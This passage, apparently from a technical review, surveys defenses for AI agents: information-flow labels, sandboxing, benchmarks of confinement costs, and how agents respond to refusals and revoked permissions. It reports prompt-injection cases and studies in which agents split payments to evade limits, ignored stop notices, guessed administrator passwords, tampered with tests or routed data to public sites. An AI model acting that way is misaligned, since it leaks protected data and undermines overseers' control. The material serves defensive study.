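Costa and colleagues report that, with suitable policies, FIDES stopped every planted instruction in AgentDojo, the agent-hijacking test also used for Progent. With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With enforcement off, hiding and revealing data reduced its performance by 6.3% relative to the basic agent. Davidovich and colleagues cite a less favorable result for labels in CaMeL, where success fell by several points and the system used 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

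A perfect score on AgentDojo is now weaker evidence that a defense works. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL and a newer system, ELBA, and found that every model resisted all 105 attacks even without policy enforcement. The better argument for FIDES is its proof, which holds however the model behaves, as long as the labels are correct.

That proof covers only direct flows, in which the data itself, or something computed from it, goes into a tool call. Suppose the agent books a meeting with an outsider on Monday if sales rose and on Tuesday if they fell. The invitation contains no sales figures, but an outsider who knows what each day means learns whether sales rose or fell. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing such signals would mean forbidding almost every outward call after the agent has read anything secret.

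### Labels that only the administrator can change

In Lampson's access matrix, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules, and neither users nor programs can relax them. In the office, mandatory control would stop a user who has not heard about the suspected leak from approving an unsafe invitation.

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which uses this approach. Each agent, tool and database receives fixed security labels in advance. While the agents work, SEAgent records a graph of how information passes between them and compares each path with the policy. It can then allow the call, block it or ask the user. Blocking is the better choice for an administrator worried about uninformed approvals.

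The graph also covers messages between agents, so a rule about the path from the database to an outsider can stop a leak even if one agent reads the records and another sends them. In tests on two sets of attacks, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate to 0% and completed ordinary tasks as often as an unprotected agent. These tests covered only hostile input, not agents that look for a substitute after losing a tool.

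Fixed labels on tools are simpler to manage than a set of readers for each piece of data, but they can be too coarse. If the calendar has the single label "can reach outsiders", a rule that keeps customer data away from such tools also blocks an invitation to the sales manager that contains customer data.

### What a tool's code touches

A label on a tool is reliable only if somebody knows what the tool does, and the tool's description may leave something out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing text to a file, but whose code also sends the text's length to an outside service that collects usage statistics.

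The prototype analyzes a tool's code before anyone uses it and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or contacting the network. If the policy forbids network access for a confidential project, the system can reject a tool that might contact the network, regardless of the tool's description. But the analysis cannot determine which file a particular call will change, because the agent chooses the file later. Used alone, it would have to reject any tool that might write outside the project folder.

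Adam and colleagues therefore ask the tool's developer to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual file or address against a policy for that call. The code analysis verifies that the developer has done so everywhere. A complete system would also need proof that the supplier's server runs the analyzed code.

In one example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project, and later to publish the project on GitHub. Both calls look harmless, but the second leaks any secret key in the file. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Their system can cut off the network for the second call, or hide the settings file so that the agent publishes only the rest of the project.

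The researchers compared four kinds of protection in three scenarios, each with one version that the system should allow and one that it should block. Their combined approach was right in all six cases, code analysis alone in five, and a fixed sandbox and no protection in three each. The researchers supplied the correct policy for every case, so this small test shows only that the system can enforce a good policy. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, and its analysis stops where a tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service. Its web limits apply to whole domains, so they cannot allow a tool to read social media posts while blocking it from publishing them.

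### What confinement costs

Boundary-Bench measures how much useful work agents lose when the environment restricts them. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 model-harness pairs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which agents complete by typing commands. They ran each task three times at each of three policy levels. At the open level, the agent had administrator rights and no restrictions. The middle level removed only the administrator rights, and the strictest also limited network and file access and tightened the privilege controls. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they encountered it as ordinary errors, such as "forbidden" or "read-only file system".

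| Model (harness) | Success, open | Success, ordinary user | Success, strictest | Change in cost, open to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 (Grok Build) | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Codex) | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
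| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GLM-5.2 (Terminus-2) | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Kimi K3 (Terminus-2) | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Codex) | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| MiniMax M3 (Terminus-2) | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max (Terminus-2) | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |

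Every pair succeeded less often and cost more under the strictest policy. Success fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5). Cost rose by between 16% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167% (Grok 4.5), so Grok 4.5 kept most of its success at a much higher cost. Most of the loss in success came from removing administrator rights at the middle level, where average success fell from 73.7% to 61.4%. It fell further, to 59.4%, at the strictest level. With three runs per task, small differences between models may be due to chance.

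A strict policy can make a task impossible, so Davidovich and colleagues also checked which tasks a competent agent could still have completed. They replayed each task's reference solution, a worked answer supplied with the benchmark, under the strictest policy. The reference solution still worked for 50 tasks. It failed for another 32, but the researchers found a different solution to each that the policy permitted. The other seven had no permitted solution because six required writing to a protected folder and one needed a file from a blocked website.

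Under the policy, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 whose reference solution still worked. An organization could therefore replay its own standard procedures under a new policy to predict where agents will struggle.

Davidovich and colleagues had complete records of blocked actions for 2,051 of the 3,204 runs under the strictest policy. The policy blocked at least one action in 675 of those 2,051 runs, about a third.

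| Kind of limit | Blocked actions | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 5,250 | 500 |
| Privileges | 392 | 283 |
| Files | 158 | 158 |
| Total | 5,800 | 675, since some runs met several kinds |

Network blocks are the most common kind partly because many are repeats. The researchers estimate that 62% were new attempts to reach a destination that the policy had already blocked in the same run. The agents did not necessarily choose to retry, because software that installs packages often retries automatically.

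On the 82 tasks that remained possible, success fell from 72.5% at the open level to 65.1% at the strictest. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Agents rarely gave up, stopping early in 2.4% of runs at the open level and 2.7% at the strictest. In a closer study of two tasks, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a program from source after the policy blocked its installation.

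These workarounds were often worthwhile. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, 46.7% of the runs with a blocked action still succeeded. An agent that stopped at its first refusal would have failed in all of these runs. But the agents could not tell from the errors whether a substitute was acceptable.

The benchmark's own checks caused some failures. One check looked for a finished program only in a place that the policy protected. After the researchers corrected it, success on that task rose from 0% to 80.6%. The main results use the original checks, so they slightly overstate the losses. There were also undeserved passes, as 13 runs passed one of the impossible tasks by submitting the expected number. Davidovich and colleagues describe one such run, in which the agent had never obtained the data and may have remembered the answer from its training.

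Boundary-Bench measures how much security restrictions hinder an agent, but not how well they protect anything. For example, its file limits prevent changes but still let the agent read every file it could read before.

### Who labels the data

Labels protect data only if somebody has classified it correctly. If an employee pastes the customer list into a file called "Meeting notes" and labels it public, the agent can send it to anyone. If the company labels every file secret to be safe, the agent can hardly work.

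Defenders of information-flow control reply that much of the classification already exists. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) suggests that the people the data concerns can register it themselves, or that a system can infer labels from contact lists and access control lists. The office could start by labeling each file with the people who can already open it. This saves work but preserves old mistakes, such as access that was never revoked for a former consultant. Unlike a filter that searches for names or account numbers, a correct label follows the data's origin, so it still applies after the data is translated or summarized.

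Unlabeled tools need a cautious default. *APPA* (2026) lets a company add labels gradually and records which sources still have unknown labels. Any call that passes its check with incomplete labels would also pass with complete ones, but missing labels block some legitimate work. The company then has a reason to fill them in, but may also be tempted to switch off the check.

Sometimes the company needs to release confidential data, for example when it sends sales totals to its auditor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that a policy authorize each such exception and that the system still enforce limits on it. The small program that computes the totals could also give them a label that lists the auditor as a permitted recipient. The agent should not be able to change labels, because it could then relabel the customer records the same way.

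### Services with a reach of their own

A permitted service may pass data on to places that the policy forbids, or bring in something that the administrator meant to block. In Boundary-Bench, for example, the reference solutions used 30 outside domains, 21 of which were not on the permitted list. But the network limits alone made only one task impossible, because in every other case agents could get an equivalent file from a permitted domain. When the policy blocked the usual source of packages for the statistics language R, agents could install the same packages from a permitted one.

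That was useful for the benchmark's tasks, but the list of permitted domains would be a poor defense against leaks. It includes GitHub and Amazon's cloud storage, where anyone can open an account, so an agent with credentials for an outside account could upload customer records there.

One reply is to combine confinement with labels. The proxy stops traffic to unknown destinations, and the label check examines who can read what the agent sends to known ones. This works only if *R* includes everyone to whom the service might pass the data, a requirement that applies Miller's behavior-based bound to readers. For example, if the calendar forwards invitations to a mailing list, the list's members belong in *R*.

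Adam and colleagues suggest that web services could publish descriptions of their effects or help to enforce the user's policy. Until services do this, the administrator has to investigate each one.

### Permitted steps that add up

A series of steps can produce a forbidden result even when each step passes its check. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to transfer $2,000 under a limit of $1,000 per transaction. The model declined when it had no tools, but when it had a payment tool, it proposed two transfers of $1,000 and made both.

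A rule can prevent this by limiting a total instead of a single payment. If *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ are the payments already made that day and *a* is the next one, the system allows it only if

*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ + *a* ≤ 1,000.

The system then needs a record that the agent cannot alter. *APPA* keeps such a log and shares it across related runs, so an agent should not be able to exceed the limit by splitting the payments among sub-agents. Somebody still has to choose the period the limit covers, because a daily limit of $1,000 allows $30,000 in a 30-day month.

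An agent can also reveal protected information through several outputs that are each allowed. Suppose a policy lets the agent release sales totals but no individual customer's figures. The agent first reports that the northern region bought goods worth $480,000, and later that the region without its largest customer bought $430,000. Anyone who sees both totals can subtract and learn that this customer spent $50,000. FIDES's short answers have the same weakness, since an agent could reveal a secret one bit at a time, as with the busy and free hours in the calendar. A system that limits each answer therefore also needs to limit what all the answers reveal together, which is an example of the aggregation bounds that Surapani and colleagues discuss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about its source. A system could add up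 these estimates over time.

A third kind of accumulation involves the history of a file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The mail tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, so a person who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse.

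Their monitor records which earlier data went into each new file. If the agent writes file *z* from inputs *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ, the file keeps the ancestry of all of them:

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

Before the agent sends report.csv, the monitor traces the file back to the individual invoices it was made from and compares them with the user's instruction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked the calls it did not approve, the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

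Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people could catch these cases themselves. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval screen and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% with a summary that connected the relevant steps. The difference between the log and the summary could be chance, but many people approved unsafe requests even when the screen contained all the evidence. Human approval is therefore a weak substitute for an automatic check, although it can help with calls that the monitor marks as unknown.

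### Results that pass through a person

An agent can cause some results without crossing any boundary that software can check. The office agent could write to the user, "The auditor is waiting for the customer records. Please forward the attached file." The user may read the records, so the message passes the label check. If the user then forwards the file from a personal account, the data leaves the company even though the agent made no forbidden call. Bob influenced the password file through Alice in the same way.

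In Jha and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 often advised the user to loosen a protection. The user may follow this advice because the agent presents it as the way to finish the job.

A defender can reply that the decision now belongs to a person who is responsible for it and can refuse, but this is fair only when the user knows why the data is confidential. The harness could show the label next to the attachment, with a warning that the file must not go to anyone outside the company.

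The company could also apply the labels to its employees. If its mail system checks the labels whenever anybody sends a file, it will block the user from forwarding the records, just as it would have blocked the agent. This covers company mail and shared folders, but it restricts everyone's work. It does not prevent a user from reading the figures to the auditor over the phone.

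## What an agent should do after a refusal

Even when every check works, a blocked agent still has an unfinished task. It has five main options:

- *Retry* the same call.
- *Use a substitute* that somebody with the authority to do so approved in advance.
- *Ask* a person to decide.
- *Skip* the step and finish the rest of the task.
- *Stop and report* what is finished, what is not, and why.

### Matching the response to the cause

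| What happened | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Retry a few times | Use an approved substitute, or report the fault |
| One call refused | Correct the call, if the refusal names a requirement that the agent can meet | Use an approved substitute, ask, or skip the step |
| Permission revoked | Stop using the resource, including any saved copy of its credential | Use a substitute that the administrator has named, or stop and report |
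| Cause unknown | Retry once, if repeating the call is harmless | Use a substitute only if it reaches no new people, costs nothing and is easy to undo. Otherwise, ask |

*Soteria* (2026) describes a system with separate rules for refusals and faults. If a proposed call would break a policy, the system discards it and gives the model the reason, so the model can propose something else. If an approved call fails because of a network timeout, the model receives the error and can try again from the same point. The system halts if a tool runs but the result contradicts the tool's specification, for example when a canceled reservation still shows as active.

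A retry may need fresh consent even after a fault. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a user confirmed a flight booking, but the first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The agent tried again without telling the user, and a policy gate blocked the second attempt. The policy required confirmation immediately before each booking, and the first attempt had used it up. An agent often changes something before retrying, and the user has not agreed to the changed version, though asking again may seem fussy when the retry is identical.

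Repeating a refused call unchanged is usually pointless, but many of the network blocks that Davidovich and colleagues recorded were repeats. Developers can limit the number of attempts. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, Codex ends the agent's turn after three consecutive refusals, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a limit of three consecutive refusals or 20 in total. Claude Code then hands over to a person, or ends the process if it is running without one.

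A technical failure does not make every substitute acceptable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Nobody had forbidden the upload to the drive, but the substitute would have let anyone read an internal report. An automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

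An agent can skip a refused step if the rest of the task does not depend on it. If the office agent cannot mail a courtesy copy of the report to a colleague, it can still deliver the report to the sales manager and mention that the copy was not sent.

A revocation may come while the agent is partway through a task. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents checking the health of a remote server would obey a notice to stop immediately, which appeared after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. In half of these runs, the notice arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. Newer models may behave differently.

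Munirathinam also tested a small program in the harness that ended the run as soon as the notice appeared. It stopped the run in all 120 tests, as designed, while agents given the same task without it stopped in only 28 of 120. An administrator who revokes a permission during a task should therefore cut off access instead of relying on the agent to comply.

Agents are more likely to stop safely if they have a proper way to report that they are stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks with a permanent barrier. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or tampered with the tests, always after gathering enough evidence that they were blocked. Such attempts occurred in 18.0% of runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When the agents also had a tool for handing the problem to a person, only 29 runs contained an unsafe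 attempt, 24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and five with Haiku 4.5.

According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an agent that cannot edit a protected file should say what is blocking it, explain what change is needed, and wait. Once the user says that the file is writable, the agent can edit it.

### AC4A's four modes

Sharma and Grossman treat refusals as a normal part of an agent's work, because the user may not have granted a permission yet or the agent may be exploring its options. Their system, AC4A, lets the user choose among four responses.

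| Mode | What happens after a refusal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent requests the missing permission and, if possible, shows exactly which access AC4A denied | The user |
| Skip | The agent suggests a workaround that avoids the resource, or asks how to proceed | The agent proposes a route, or the user chooses one |
| Infer | A language model writes the missing permission and waits for approval | The user |
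| YOLO | A language model writes and grants the permission, and the agent retries until it has the permissions it needs | The language model |

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure modes, provided the user creates the permissions by hand. In Infer and YOLO, a model writes the permissions, and an attacker could manipulate it through prompt injection, for instance with an email that makes the task appear to require access to the whole calendar. The user can still reject the proposed permissions in Infer mode, but the only safeguard in YOLO mode is a log of what the model granted, so Sharma and Grossman recommend YOLO only for experiments or when a later audit is enough.

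YOLO mode would also defeat a withdrawal. If the administrator removed the office agent's mail permission, the model could grant it again as soon as the agent tried to send the report.

In Skip mode, the agent avoids the withdrawn resource but may still pursue the forbidden result through a substitute. The office agent, for example, could propose a calendar invitation. In Ask mode, the agent may send its request to a user who has not heard about the suspected leak, although Sharma and Grossman note that a company could let only supervisors or its legal department grant permissions.

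### What a refusal should reveal

Developers disagree about how much to tell an agent when a system refuses its call. Some give the reason, some hide it, and some remove forbidden tools from the agent's view so that it doesn't request them.

An agent that knows which result is forbidden can work out whether it may use a shared folder instead of mail. In Codex's Auto-review mode, a second agent reviews any action that would cross the boundary of the confined environment. If it refuses, Codex gives the main agent the reason and the instruction "Do not pursue the same outcome via workaround, indirect execution, or policy circumvention." The main agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask. By default, this treats a withdrawal as forbidding the result, not only the use of the withdrawn resource.

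*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The reviewer examined 720 and refused seven. The main agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and asked the user after the other three. The sample shows that agents can recover after an explained refusal, but it has no unexplained refusals for comparison.

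*LEANGUARD* (2026) makes that comparison with five models. When the refusal included feedback about the unmet requirement, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents met the requirement and successfully repeated the call for 9.1% of refused actions, up from 5.5%. For example, an agent could look up the user or obtain a missing confirmation. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback seems to reduce wasted attempts, but it was mostly useful where the agent could meet the requirement.

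The wording matters too. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested search agents on questions their sources could not answer, so the right response was to give no answer. The figures below are averages for Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B.

| What the search tool returned | How often the agents gave no answer |
|---|---|
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare refusal | 79.5% |
| A refusal with an explanation | 83.7% |
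| A refusal with a direct instruction | 92.5% |

A bare refusal had no more effect than an empty list, and an instruction helped more than an explanation. A third agent, Search-R1, almost always answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning included a finding it had never seen. These tests measured unsupported answers, not attempts to bypass a prohibition, so they are only indirect evidence about withdrawals.

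Munirathinam had agents log in to a server to check its free disk space, and the server displayed a notice at login forbidding automated access. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini each withdrew in all 20 of their runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Without a notice, agents completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice clearly changed their behavior. But Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored it in nearly half of its runs, so a notice cannot replace a permission check.

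### Hiding the reason

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, argue that a refusal should give the agent no reason at all. In their system, a language model plans the tool calls, and ordinary code then checks and runs them. The code allows a call only if it meets three conditions:

- The tool is on the list for this task.
- The call's impact, such as reading, writing or deleting, does not exceed a limit that the model cannot change.
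- Where the resource needs outside clearance, a separate service approves the call.

If a call fails these checks, the model receives a generic error that it cannot distinguish from a fault. Guerin and Guerin worry that an agent that learns why a system blocked its command can rephrase the command, try another tool or probe for the edge of the policy. They criticize Progent for returning blocked calls to the agent as messages.

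Guerin and Guerin support this argument with work by Nasr and colleagues from 2025, in which attackers who adapted to a defense's behavior broke all 12 defenses they tried. This is good evidence that determined attackers learn from feedback, but it does not show that agents do so during ordinary tasks, or that hiding the reason would stop them. Guerin and Guerin's own experiments measured speed, completion and answer quality, so they did not test their case for hiding the reason.

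An agent that gets a generic error still learns that its call failed. Suppose a hidden rule limits the number of records per message to somewhere between 1 and 1,024. An agent that halves the range with each attempt can find the limit in ten tries. Concealing the reason slows this kind of search only if the system also limits the number of attempts.

The larger problem is that, after a failure, a model in KAIJU repairs the plan by changing the arguments, choosing another tool or skipping the step. It cannot ask the user, because Guerin and Guerin regard asking as a way of abandoning work. In one of their comparisons, a conventional agent found that a software package was missing and asked for permission to install it, while KAIJU found another way to do the calculation and finished in 31.7 seconds.

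That persistence is useful after a fault. But if the gate had blocked the office agent's mail, the agent might try the calendar in the same repair step, because the model would have no way to know that customer data must stay inside the company. The clearance service receives the call's arguments, so it could still refuse an invitation to an outside guest. If the administrator had overlooked that route, though, a well-behaved agent could leak the data without knowing that anyone objected.

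### Removing forbidden tools from view

An agent cannot choose a tool it does not know about. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) put a proxy between the agent and 507 tools. The proxy lists only the tools the agent's role permits. It also checks each call, in case the agent invents a tool name or finds one in a planted instruction.

Uppala wrote 200 requests designed to draw agents toward a forbidden tool. In one, the user claims to be the chief financial officer and tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund.

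| Model | All tools visible | All visible, with a written list of permitted tools | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages show how often each model chose a forbidden tool. The zeros follow from the design, whatever the models do. The other figures probably overstate the danger, because the test did not let the models decline to choose a tool.

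Uppala also tested the models on 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, and allowed them to decline. With the forbidden tools removed, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases and Qwen in 86%. Llama made no call in only 29%, so it called a permitted but unsuitable tool for most requests. The models explicitly refused only 22% to 37% of the requests, so a user would often not learn that the agent lacked the right tool.

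Removing a tool also leaves the agent with other ways to do the same task. If mail disappears from the office agent's tool list, the agent may assume the calendar is the normal way to deliver reports.

### The assumption behind the dispute

These designs differ mainly in what their developers expect an agent to do with information about a policy. Developers who expect the agent to cooperate explain a refusal so that it can avoid the forbidden result, while those who expect an attacker to control the agent withhold the reason because it can help the agent find a gap in the policy. Removing tools requires no assumption about the agent's motives, but the administrator must know every tool that could cause harm.

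An administrator often cannot know whether the agent receiving a refusal will be cooperative, since a planted instruction can turn it into an attacker's tool during a task. A sensible compromise is to reveal the forbidden result but not how the system detects it. For example, a cooperative agent needs to know that customer data must not leave the company. If the refusal also explains that the message contained more than five account numbers, an attacker can respond by sending five at a time.

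The compromise is safest when the checks cover results instead of particular tools, because knowing the rule then doesn't reveal a way around it. This is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, that security should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how a mechanism works. Some reasons need to stay secret. If the administrator suspects that an employee leaked the data, a notice about the investigation could warn that employee. In that case, the notice can say which result is forbidden and whom to contact, without giving the reason.

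### Asking people for approval

Asking a person protects the data only if that person examines the request. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. In a separate study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

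The testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Still, the decline during a session suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may examine plans more closely, or they may dislike them for reasons unrelated to safety.

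Frequent prompts also lead people to grant permanent approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Many rules covered every command that starts Python, which can run almost any program. Trębacz and colleagues found the same rule among a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. A rule like this could reopen the office agent's command-line route to an outside server without another prompt.

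Both companies try to limit such grants. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores standing rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. OpenAI recommends allowing specific commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, and widening the confined environment slightly when too many harmless actions need review. When a user overrides one of Codex's refusals, the approval covers one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it if company policy does not let the user make the exception.

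Automatic reviewers also make mistakes about consent. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

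A useful request should therefore name the closed route, the proposed substitute and the authority that the substitute would add. "Allow calendar access?" contains none of this. The office agent could instead write:

> The administrator has withdrawn mail, so I cannot mail the sales report to the sales manager. I could save it in her team's folder instead, which would not require a new permission. Two other people can open that folder, and both can already read the customer records. May I save it there?

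Whoever reads the request can see that the substitute would let two more people read the data, and that neither would learn anything new. For an invitation to an outside guest, the same format would show that somebody outside the company could read the data. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when a summary connected the relevant steps, which gives this format some support. The agent should send the request to the administrator, not the user.

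### A specimen withdrawal notice

A clear notice can spare the agent from asking many of these questions. Munirathinam's format includes optional fields for the reason, scope, contact and expiry. The illustration below adds fields for the forbidden result and the permitted substitutes, which determine whether the agent may use another route.

The harness should deliver the notice as a message from the administrator rather than in a command's output, where an outsider could forge one. In Munirathinam's test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the agents never acknowledged a notice to stop when it appeared in a command's output. The notice does not grant permissions or replace the checks on what leaves the company. Its wording is illustrative and untested.

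| Item | Illustrative notice to the office agent |
|---|---|
| Resource withdrawn | The mail sender, for you and any agent you start |
| Reason | Customer data may have reached someone outside the company. We are investigating. |
| Forbidden result | Do not let customer data reach anyone outside the company, whether through another tool, another agent or a person. |
| Permitted substitutes | You may save the weekly sales report in the sales manager's folder. Do not change who can open the folder. Ask before using any other substitute. |
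| Expiry | Monday at 5 p.m., unless the administrator extends the withdrawal |
| Whom to ask | Ask the administrator on duty, not the person who requested the report. If nobody answers, save your work and report what is unfinished. |
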